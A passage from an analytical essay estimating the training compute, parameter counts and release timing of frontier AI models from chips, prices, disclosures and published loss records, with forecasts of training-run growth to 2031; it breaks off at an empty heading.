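A shortage of text would also raise the high estimate. The high case needs about 530 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes only 200 trillion are available. His equal-split rule would increase the high case from 4.4 to 7.2 trillion active parameters. The low case needs only 114 trillion tokens, so it wouldn't change.

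### Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth

xAI disclosed more about Grok 3 than most of its rivals do about their models. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company used at least 10 times as much computation for pretraining as it had for Grok 2, on infrastructure that included 200,000 H100s. It gave no parameter count. Epoch AI estimates 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok 2, so the statement implies at least 3e26 for Grok 3, and the group's own estimate of 4.6e26 fits. A forecaster who assumed that all 200,000 chips ran for 100 days at 40% utilisation in BF16 would have got 6.8e26, about 1.5 times too high.

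The size can be checked too. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Under Nesov's assumptions, 4.6e26 FLOP would train a model with 0.8 trillion active parameters and a total of 6.4 trillion, about twice Musk's figure. Assuming 500 tokens per active parameter instead gives a total of 3.1 trillion. This match doesn't prove that xAI trained a smaller model on more text than Nesov assumed, because a lower ratio of total to active parameters would also explain the difference, and Musk didn't say how many parameters were active. Three trillion is also more than twice the memory limit that Nesov calculated for H100 servers, which confirms that the limit is soft.

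Guesses about Grok 4 varied much more. Transformer reported that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, while others put it closer to 1e26. Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 lies between them.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the best test of the step from compute to parameters. Meta announced it in April 2025 with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Epoch AI used the parameter count and the amount of training data to make a preliminary estimate of 5.2e25 FLOP for its training compute, which implies about 30 trillion tokens, or 104 per active parameter. Applied to that compute, Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter would have predicted 269 billion active and 2.2 trillion total parameters. Both predictions are within about 10% of what Meta announced.

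Estimating Behemoth's training compute from Meta's chips would have been far less accurate. Meta had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s at the end of 2024. A third of them could have performed 6.8e26 FLOP in 100 days, 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for Behemoth. That would have supported almost a trillion active parameters, more than three times as many as the model had. The chip-based figure was correct as an upper limit but far too high as a prediction of what Meta would build.

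### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute or size. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4e25 FLOP, apparently inferred from benchmark scores. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* (2026) estimates roughly 6e26 FLOP, assuming OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 H100s for three months in FP8. With Nesov's ratios, the first estimate implies 0.3 trillion active and 2.4 trillion total parameters, and the second implies 0.9 and 7.2 trillion.

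The higher estimate is more plausible. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, 90% of the errors were between a factor of 1.1 and 5, and the result for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI's later cost estimates also support a higher figure. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. A worked example in the article uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. Even that amount would pay for 2e26 FLOP at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, three times the figure in the list.

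GPT-4.5's price and training method also suggest that it is a big model. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks this probably reflects its size. He also quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that the training run needed more compute than any one cluster could supply. A forecaster who had counted only the chips at OpenAI's largest site would have underestimated the largest model it could train.

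Output speed could also indicate the model's size. Nesov calculates that a model with 7.2 trillion parameters would have needed five 8-GPU B200 servers and could have produced at most 44 tokens per second. If users got faster output before OpenAI had enough GB200 racks, the model was smaller than he thinks.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had many more chips by then, but Epoch AI concludes that it very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Part of the explanation is a change in post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. After that, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining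 compute, and required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could do what had previously taken $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

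The new methods let OpenAI use less compute, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 mostly because it lacked time. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality tasks that take months to prepare. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023.

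OpenAI also couldn't easily spare the chips for a much larger run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. At 40% utilisation in BF16 for 100 days, the run would have needed about 290,000 H100s. Josh You thought that using about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

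OpenAI supplied new evidence in November 2026 when it published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. This fits Epoch AI's account well, and it also fits Nesov's suspicion that OpenAI built o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. But loss also depends on the data and training methods, so nobody can convert it directly into FLOP. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of unseen text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

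### Musk's 6 and 10 trillion parameters

In April 2026, Musk said that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. Both claims were believable given the number of chips at Colossus 2, which had 110,000 GB200 GPUs in January and twice as many by April. At 1,000 TFLOP/s each, the January GPUs could perform about 9.5e26 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model with roughly 1.1 trillion active and 9 trillion total parameters on Nesov's assumptions.

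Neither model had clearly appeared by early December. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk describing it as faster and cheaper than comparable models, which doesn't suggest that it is especially large. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining but was "not yet incredible", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). SpaceXAI does not appear to have said whether Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.8 came from the runs that Musk described in April.

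Musk has linked the 6-trillion figure to Grok 5, which has been delayed repeatedly. In August 2025 he promised it by the end of that year, and in November he changed this to the first quarter of 2026. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reports that in August 2026 SpaceX still planned to release it that year. By November 2026, Musk was predicting that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which could mean early 2027. A developer's statement about a model in training is therefore good evidence of what the developer is attempting, but not of what it will release or when.

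IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who* (2026) repeats a rumour that xAI was training Grok 5 on 200,000 GPUs at Colossus that drew nearly a gigawatt. That would be almost 5 kilowatts per GPU, more than twice what even a GPU in a GB200 system needs. SpaceX later said in a securities filing that the training site was Colossus 2.

### Inferring size from price

Anthropic has not published the training compute or size of its Claude Mythos models. Nesov estimates 1.3e27 FLOP, 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion total parameters for Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. He assumes, without confirmation from Anthropic, that the company pretrained it for three months on about 300 megawatts of chips (either 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s) at 40% utilisation in FP8.

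The same total had circulated as a rumour. Ainauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) traces the figure to a March report by the website Geeky Gadgets and finds no announcement or technical paper supporting it. The match with Nesov's estimate proves little, because he assumes the model has 8 times as many total parameters as active ones. A ratio of 4 would give 5 trillion, and a ratio of 30 would give 39 trillion.

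Input prices are a separate check on the number of active parameters, which largely determines the cost of processing input. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. In the forum discussion *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, one commenter inferred that it had about five times as many active parameters. Anthropic then priced Mythos 5 at $10, twice as much as Opus 4.6. Nesov now thinks it has at most twice as many active parameters, partly because he doubts that Anthropic used more than four times the compute it had used for Opus 4.

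That argument depends on how much compute Opus 4 took, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 1.5e26 FLOP. It started from Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and scaled up from there. If this estimate and Nesov's for Mythos 5 are both right, Anthropic would have increased compute almost ninefold between the two models, and the active parameters should have roughly tripled.

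An error in price also changes the estimate by the same factor, while an error in compute changes it only by the square root of that factor. Suppose a company's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving, could be between 50% and 85%. The cost behind a given price could then vary by a factor of 3.3, and so could the estimated number of active parameters.

### Which model was Spud?

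On 24 March 2026 a news report said that OpenAI had recently finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a month later, Nesov argued that it was probably a different model. A month seemed too short to turn a newly pretrained model into a product, and GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and far less than Mythos Preview. He suspected that Spud was a larger model, comparable to Mythos, which OpenAI hadn't released yet.

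Then Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5. Nesov corrected his post and concluded that OpenAI probably had no model of Mythos's size at that time. His reading of the price may well have been right, but he had wrongly assumed that the codename belonged to another model. He had therefore inferred that OpenAI was planning a very large model without any new evidence about its chips.

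The correction also changed the interpretation of a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 11 March he said that the company was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a page that collects statements about the model, lists this as a probable reference to GPT-6. Nesov now thinks that Altman meant GPT-5.5, and that the work at Abilene was reinforcement learning. If so, an analyst who used those chips to estimate GPT-6's pretraining compute would have been counting chips used for GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning.

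Invented specifications can look convincing. *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, describes a release that never happened. It claims that OpenAI released "GPT-6 Spud" on 14 April with 5 to 6 trillion parameters, about 10% of them active, after training on roughly 100,000 H100s.

Nesov later said that OpenAI might have used as much as 1.3e27 FLOP for GPT-5.5. The published loss figures make this less likely, because GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's data and methods had improved in the year between the two models, it should have needed less compute to reach that loss.

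### GPT-6 Astra

Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", an unusually direct figure. PC Gamer read this as more than 100,000 server racks, which would hold over 7 million GPUs. But Brockman called the training OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so the figure counts GPUs rather than racks.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) places the run at Abilene and says it lasted 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for the duration. The cost it gives, $500 million to $1 billion, is the number of GPUs multiplied by the duration and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, so it doesn't confirm the duration.

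At 1,000 TFLOP/s each, 100,000 GPUs perform 7.8e26 to 1.0e27 FLOP in 90 to 120 days. By Nesov's ratios, a model trained with this much computation would have 1.0 to 1.2 trillion active parameters and 8.3 to 9.6 trillion total parameters. If half of the computation went to reinforcement learning, the model would have 5.9 to 6.8 trillion total parameters.

The number of chips matches the number in Abilene's first two buildings, the only ones operating before late May. A forecaster who assumed that OpenAI would use all 400,000 GPUs planned for the site would have overestimated the number of chips fourfold and the model's size twofold. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend from Grok 4 in July 2025 would also have predicted too much compute: a run of about 3.3e27 FLOP by September 2026, three or four times the estimate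 for Astra.

Rumours describe an OpenAI model with about 10 trillion parameters, but disagree about which model it is. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* attributes that size to Astra. It also gives Spud's size as 4 trillion "tokens", apparently meaning parameters, and says that a separate, larger model called Doug would follow later in the year. The Russian report *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* (2026) contradicts this account of Doug. It cites another leaker, who said that Doug was the base model for Astra, and that its successor, Bel, has more than 10 trillion parameters and is similar in size to GPT-4.5. ApXML's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the parameters and architecture as undisclosed.

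| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Total parameters | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 3 trillion | Disclosure, with compute estimated from hardware |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 3 trillion | Disclosed size, with compute estimated by Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 (preliminary) | nearly 2 trillion | Disclosure |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 to 6e26 | 2.4 to 7.2 trillion | Benchmarks, price and an assumed cluster |
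| GPT-5 | less than GPT-4.5 | unknown | Inference from OpenAI's shift to post-training |
| GPT-5.5 | at most 1.3e27 | about 4 trillion | Price for its general class, rumour for the number |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3e27 | 10 trillion | Assumed cluster, price and rumour |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.8e26 to 1.0e27 | 6 to 10 trillion | Disclosed chip count, unsourced duration and rumour |
| Grok 5 | unknown | 6 trillion | Musk's statements before release |

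### How much can anyone check?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models that probably took more than 1e25 FLOP to train, but the group rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. None of those nine was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight of the 19 models from these companies, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no estimate. The usual fallback for a closed model is to estimate its training compute from benchmark scores, but Epoch AI doesn't do this for reasoning models because they also use a lot of computation when they answer. Almost every frontier model is now a reasoning model, so this fallback no longer works for them.

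Developers have disclosed little since then. Musk has given total parameter counts, Huang and Brockman have given the number of chips used for one model, and OpenAI has published its loss figures. No developer has published both the training compute and the number of active parameters for any closed model in the table, and testing the whole calculation requires both.

Nobody can give a measured error rate for estimates of recent closed models. Most comparisons are between outside estimates, which often share assumptions. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles a large table of model sizes, says that trade secrecy makes it impossible to establish the true values. When he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, he means a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with a wider margin. He and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI both estimated that OpenAI's o1 has about 200 billion parameters, which OpenAI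 has neither confirmed nor denied. Erdil warned that his estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The models that can be checked may also be unrepresentative. Meta disclosed Behemoth's design, and Musk tends to announce large numbers. The most secretive companies may make different choices about size and training data, so a method that works for Behemoth could still fail for Claude.

Even plain forecasts are hard to score. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-4.5, and Huang's chip count suggests that this was right. You's forecast that nobody would pretrain a model with 1e27 FLOP before 2027 is still undecided. Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 would refute it, while the estimate for Astra is almost exactly 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI also projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the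 start of 2027, or 10 and 80 in alternative scenarios. That date is now less than a month away, but developers haven't published training compute for most of the models that might count.

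## What do construction schedules say about the dates of larger training runs?

Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, came out 30 months later, in September 2026. Training probably took only three or four of those months. To predict when a future run will happen, a forecaster has to add up the other delays and judge whether the developer will use its new chips for a larger run.

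### From a chip announcement to a released model

Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, eight or nine months after announcing them. According to Epoch AI, the first building at Abilene began operating in late September 2025 and the second in late December. The two buildings together hold about as many GPUs as OpenAI used for Astra. If OpenAI trained Astra there, it released the model about nine months after it had all the chips.

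| Stage | Typical length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to first sales | 8 to 9 months | Blackwell |
| Sale to working chip | 6 weeks to 6 months | Epoch AI's assumption |
| First racks to a large pretraining run | several months to a year | GB200 racks |
| Pretraining | 2 to 4 months | Erben and colleagues |
| End of pretraining to release | 1 month or more | GPT-5.5 |

The stages take from roughly a year and a half to well over two years in total. Construction overlaps with most of them and often starts before the chips exist. Google's Goodnight site had no working chips in May 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to become the world's largest site in October 2027. Satellite images can therefore give more than two years' warning of a large site.

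Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, began shipping in volume in the autumn of 2026. Astra came about 21 months after Blackwell's first sales, and the same delay would put the first comparable model trained on Rubin in mid-2028. It could well come sooner, because Rubin's first racks also join 72 GPUs and operators have already learned to run racks of that size.

### The largest site

A larger site lets a developer carry out a bigger run without having to link several campuses. Since August 2024, the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The table shows some of the record holders and what each could do in a 100-day run in FP8:

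| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | FLOP at 40% utilisation | FLOP at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 6.8e26 | 3.4e26 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 300,000 | 2.1e27 | 1.0e27 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 5.2e27 | 2.6e27 |
| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 7.5e27 | 3.8e27 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 1.0e28 | 5.0e27 |
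| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 1.4e28 | 6.8e27 |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 2.4e28 | 1.2e28 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 2.5e28 | 1.3e28 |

Nvidia has not reached 40% of the FP8 peak in its published tests of Blackwell chips, so the last column is more realistic. Forecasters still often use 40%, which serves as an upper limit.

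The growth rate comes from a line fitted to only ten observations. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI estimates an 80% chance that its capacity figures are within a factor of 1.3 of the true values, and an 80% chance that its dates are within three months. When the analysts varied capacities and dates by about that much in 1,000 simulations, most of the growth rates were between 2.3x and 5.1x per year.

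The doubling in the size of the largest site will probably pause. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It made that projection when it estimated Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the site has since grown by a third. Even so, the trend line reaches 2.9 million by July 2027, about twice the site's current size. Epoch AI expects the record to return to its trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open. But the trend line reaches about 5.3 million in January 2028, so Hyperion's 3.7 million would only just fall inside the 90% prediction interval.

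Hyperion's date also looks approximate. In the data behind the trend, the site goes from no working chips on 1 December 2026 to all 3.7 million H100-equivalents at once on 1 January 2028. Three other sites have the same January date, which suggests that the analysts knew roughly when these sites would be ready but not the month. Epoch AI itself says that new sites are more likely to be delayed than to open early.

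Of the three record sites projected for late 2027 and early 2028, Goodnight is for Google DeepMind, Hyperion is for Meta, and Cedar Rapids has no listed owner or user. OpenAI's next large increase in single-site capacity is Stargate UAE, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, about twice Abilene's capacity. Anthropic's is New Carlisle, which Epoch AI expects to reach 1.7 million in March 2028. If either company wants its largest run to grow much faster than these sites allow, it will have to link sites.

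### Forecasts to 2031

Pilz and colleagues studied supercomputers up to March 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, a slower trend than Epoch AI's. They extended that trend to project a leading system in June 2030 with 2 million chips, 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. Seven doublings from Colossus's 2.0e20 FLOP/s in BF16 give about 2.6e22 FLOP/s, so each of those chips would need to be more than ten times as fast as an H100.

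Developers are ahead of that schedule so far. Doubling every nine months from 200,000 H100s in March 2025 would have given about 930,000 H100-equivalents by November 2026, but Colossus 2 had 1.475 million by then. The trend gives 2.7 million by January 2028, while Hyperion is projected to have 3.7 million.

Nesov forecasts the size of the largest pretraining run, not of the largest system. He expects 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026, 6e27 in 2027, 2e28 in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031. He assumes Anthropic will have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and thinks OpenAI may have as much. A third of 10 gigawatts would power Blackwell chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s. In FP8 at 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.5e28 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than he forecasts for 2028.

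Nesov's estimates rise by a factor of 3.9 a year until 2028 and by a factor of 2.2 a year after that. He also estimates that the 2028 run will need 4.5 times as much unique text as a developer has, and that the 2031 run will need 15 times as much.

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that the world's chip supply would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach about 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, with 15% to 20% going to the leading developer. Its hardware forecast has held up well. At Dean's growth rate, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become 102 million in two years, and recent growth has been faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its capacity in 2027 to be in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts of Blackwell chips, OpenAI would have about 14.5 million H100-equivalents,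 just below Dean's range of 15 to 20 million.

Training runs are behind the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, by late 2025 a fictional leading company has already trained a model with 1e27 FLOP and is building data centres for a 1e28 run. Astra reached about 1e27 FLOP almost a year later, according to outside estimates. The capacity for a 1e28 run arrived no earlier than November 2026, at Colossus 2, and that date assumes 40% utilisation in FP8.

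The table puts the forecasts on one scale. Nesov's are his own figures, and the others assume 100 days in FP8 at 40% utilisation:

| Forecast | Chips in the run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's projected record | one site | January 2028 | 2.5e28 |
| Dean | a third of the leader's fleet | end of 2027 | 3.4e28 to 4.6e28 |
| Nesov | about a third of a fleet | 2028 | 2e28 |
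| Pilz and colleagues | one system | June 2030 | 1.8e29 |
| Nesov | about a third of a fleet | 2031 | 2.2e29 |

The estimates for the start of 2028 differ by little more than a factor of two, which changes the size of the model by a factor of about 1.5. But they are not really independent, because they all assume that developers keep buying chips at close to the recent pace. A fall in investment would make all of them wrong.

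### Dates that slipped

Nesov was more optimistic in December 2024, just after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set records on several hard benchmarks. He thought the results would help fund training systems costing $150 billion, built in 2026 and 2027, that could pretrain a model with 5e28 FLOP. No such system exists at the end of 2026, and the sites projected for late 2027 could manage about half of that 5e28 FLOP at best. His newer projection reaches only 2e28 FLOP in 2028.

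People have also misjudged training compute from OpenAI's version numbers. Epoch AI notes that each whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-4 took roughly 2e25 FLOP. Two more 100-fold increases would have put GPT-6 at 2e29 FLOP, about 200 times the estimate for Astra.

Other dates moved because a company had announced planned work as if it were finished. In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but it came close to that only about five months later. Grok 5 is at least a year behind his original schedule. The forecaster who had predicted a 10-gigawatt OpenAI cluster for 2027 or 2028 withdrew the date.

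Sometimes a planned data center expansion goes ahead for a different company. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, but Crusoe is still building an expansion there, now for Microsoft. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. An analyst relying only on satellite images would have estimated the size and date about right but would have attributed the expansion to the wrong company.

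A developer may also decide to delay a training run for reasons that construction records don't show. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

### What could slow the growth

Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.1 gigawatts of IT power if they were Blackwell chips, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. Newer chips would need less. A shortage of power is more likely to delay a single huge site than a developer's whole fleet, because fibre can link smaller sites. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario, linking them makes up a tiny fraction of the total cost.

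Money looks like the harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that companies' capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and AI spending already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies funding it. Those companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At those rates, the companies can buy about 2.2 times (1.7 × 1.3) as much new computing power each year as the year before. Actual growth in 2025 was somewhat faster, at 2.7-fold.

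The leading developers have been growing faster than their suppliers by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI also planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. The leading developers' share can still grow, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

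Leading AI companies could quickly run out of room to grow faster than the world's stock of computing power. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together hold 20% of that stock quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. They would run out of room sooner if Google, Meta and others are expanding at the same pace. There are already some signs of strain, as the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

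Once the leaders can't take a larger share, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A slowdown wouldn't stop progress, because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

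If Astra took 1e27 FLOP and the largest runs grow in step with the chips, the first run of 1e29 FLOP would come in early 2030 at fourfold yearly growth and in late 2030 at threefold growth. At 2.2-fold growth, the rate implied by Nesov's estimates for 2028 to 2031, it would come in mid-2032.

Training runs could grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers have not been using all the chips they already have. In BF16, all eight buildings at Abilene could do about 3.5 times as much computation in 100 days as Astra's training seems to have taken. Epoch AI made the same point in 2025, when OpenAI was adding chips but shrinking its final training runs. It expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long".

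### OpenAI's loss record

Even a correct date for a larger run may be of little help in predicting when better models will arrive. In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Each loss is a log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to a choice between about 2.1.

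The table sets some of these losses beside scores on an index that Anthropic uses internally to combine many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives most of the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
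| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown |

Pretraining loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell steeply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for this acceleration is 4 to 10 times.

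Steady growth in compute can't produce a bend like that. In the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the last, so constant growth should flatten the curve over time. Either OpenAI suddenly used much more compute, or it found better methods or data. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent AI that automates the research. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

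In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) objects that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied the research it had saved up, and used its spare chips for a few quick increases in scale. Brockman described Spud, which became GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming together, and it appeared almost exactly where the curve bends. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for these increases if the largest runs take three or four months.

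This fits OpenAI's explanation well and would mean that part of the drop can't be repeated. But GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Most of the drop came in the models after GPT-5.5, so later increases in scale, or newer research, must have contributed more to it than the backlog that arrived with Spud.

Mowshowitz mentions a worry about the measurement itself, which is that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and be harder to predict, which raises the loss even if the model is no worse. This could hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokeniser again.

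Microsoft's test of its own MAI-2 model provides a partial check. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft used the same data and tokeniser and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Since another company can also reach losses well below GPT-4.5's, the fall is less likely to come from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data.

### Anthropic's smaller runs

Anthropic published its own record on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies to OpenAI's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 paper behind the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token.

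Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first Claude in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (0.279). It fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast, between Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and an unreleased model in November (0.225). These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's because the test data differ, but improvement sped up at both companies, though by much less at Anthropic. OpenAI's backlog of research can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so at least some of the improvement seems to have been more general.

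IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some with far less. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

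This is hard to reconcile with Nesov's 1.3e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5. "Most" allows exceptions, and Mythos 5 may be one. If it isn't, Nesov's estimate is at least 13 times too high. Under his ratios, a 1e26 FLOP run would produce a model with at most 0.37 trillion active and 3 trillion total parameters, instead of 1.3 trillion and 10 trillion.

At 40% utilisation in FP8, the chips Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025 could perform 1e26 FLOP in about 30 hours, so a lack of chips was not what held it back. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A new site could therefore speed up Anthropic's progress without leading to a larger pretraining run.

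Nesov's forecast of abilities depends on the same disputed number. The training runs he projects grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028. He doubles that because the later model has a higher ratio of total to active parameters, then subtracts about a third because training text is scarce, for a gain of roughly 20-fold. He compares this with an earlier pair of models about that far apart and concludes that the 2028 model might be as far ahead of Mythos 5 as Mythos 5 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1. If Anthropic made that earlier jump mostly with better algorithms, the jump isn't evidence of how much a 20-fold increase in compute would improve a model.

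### From loss to ability

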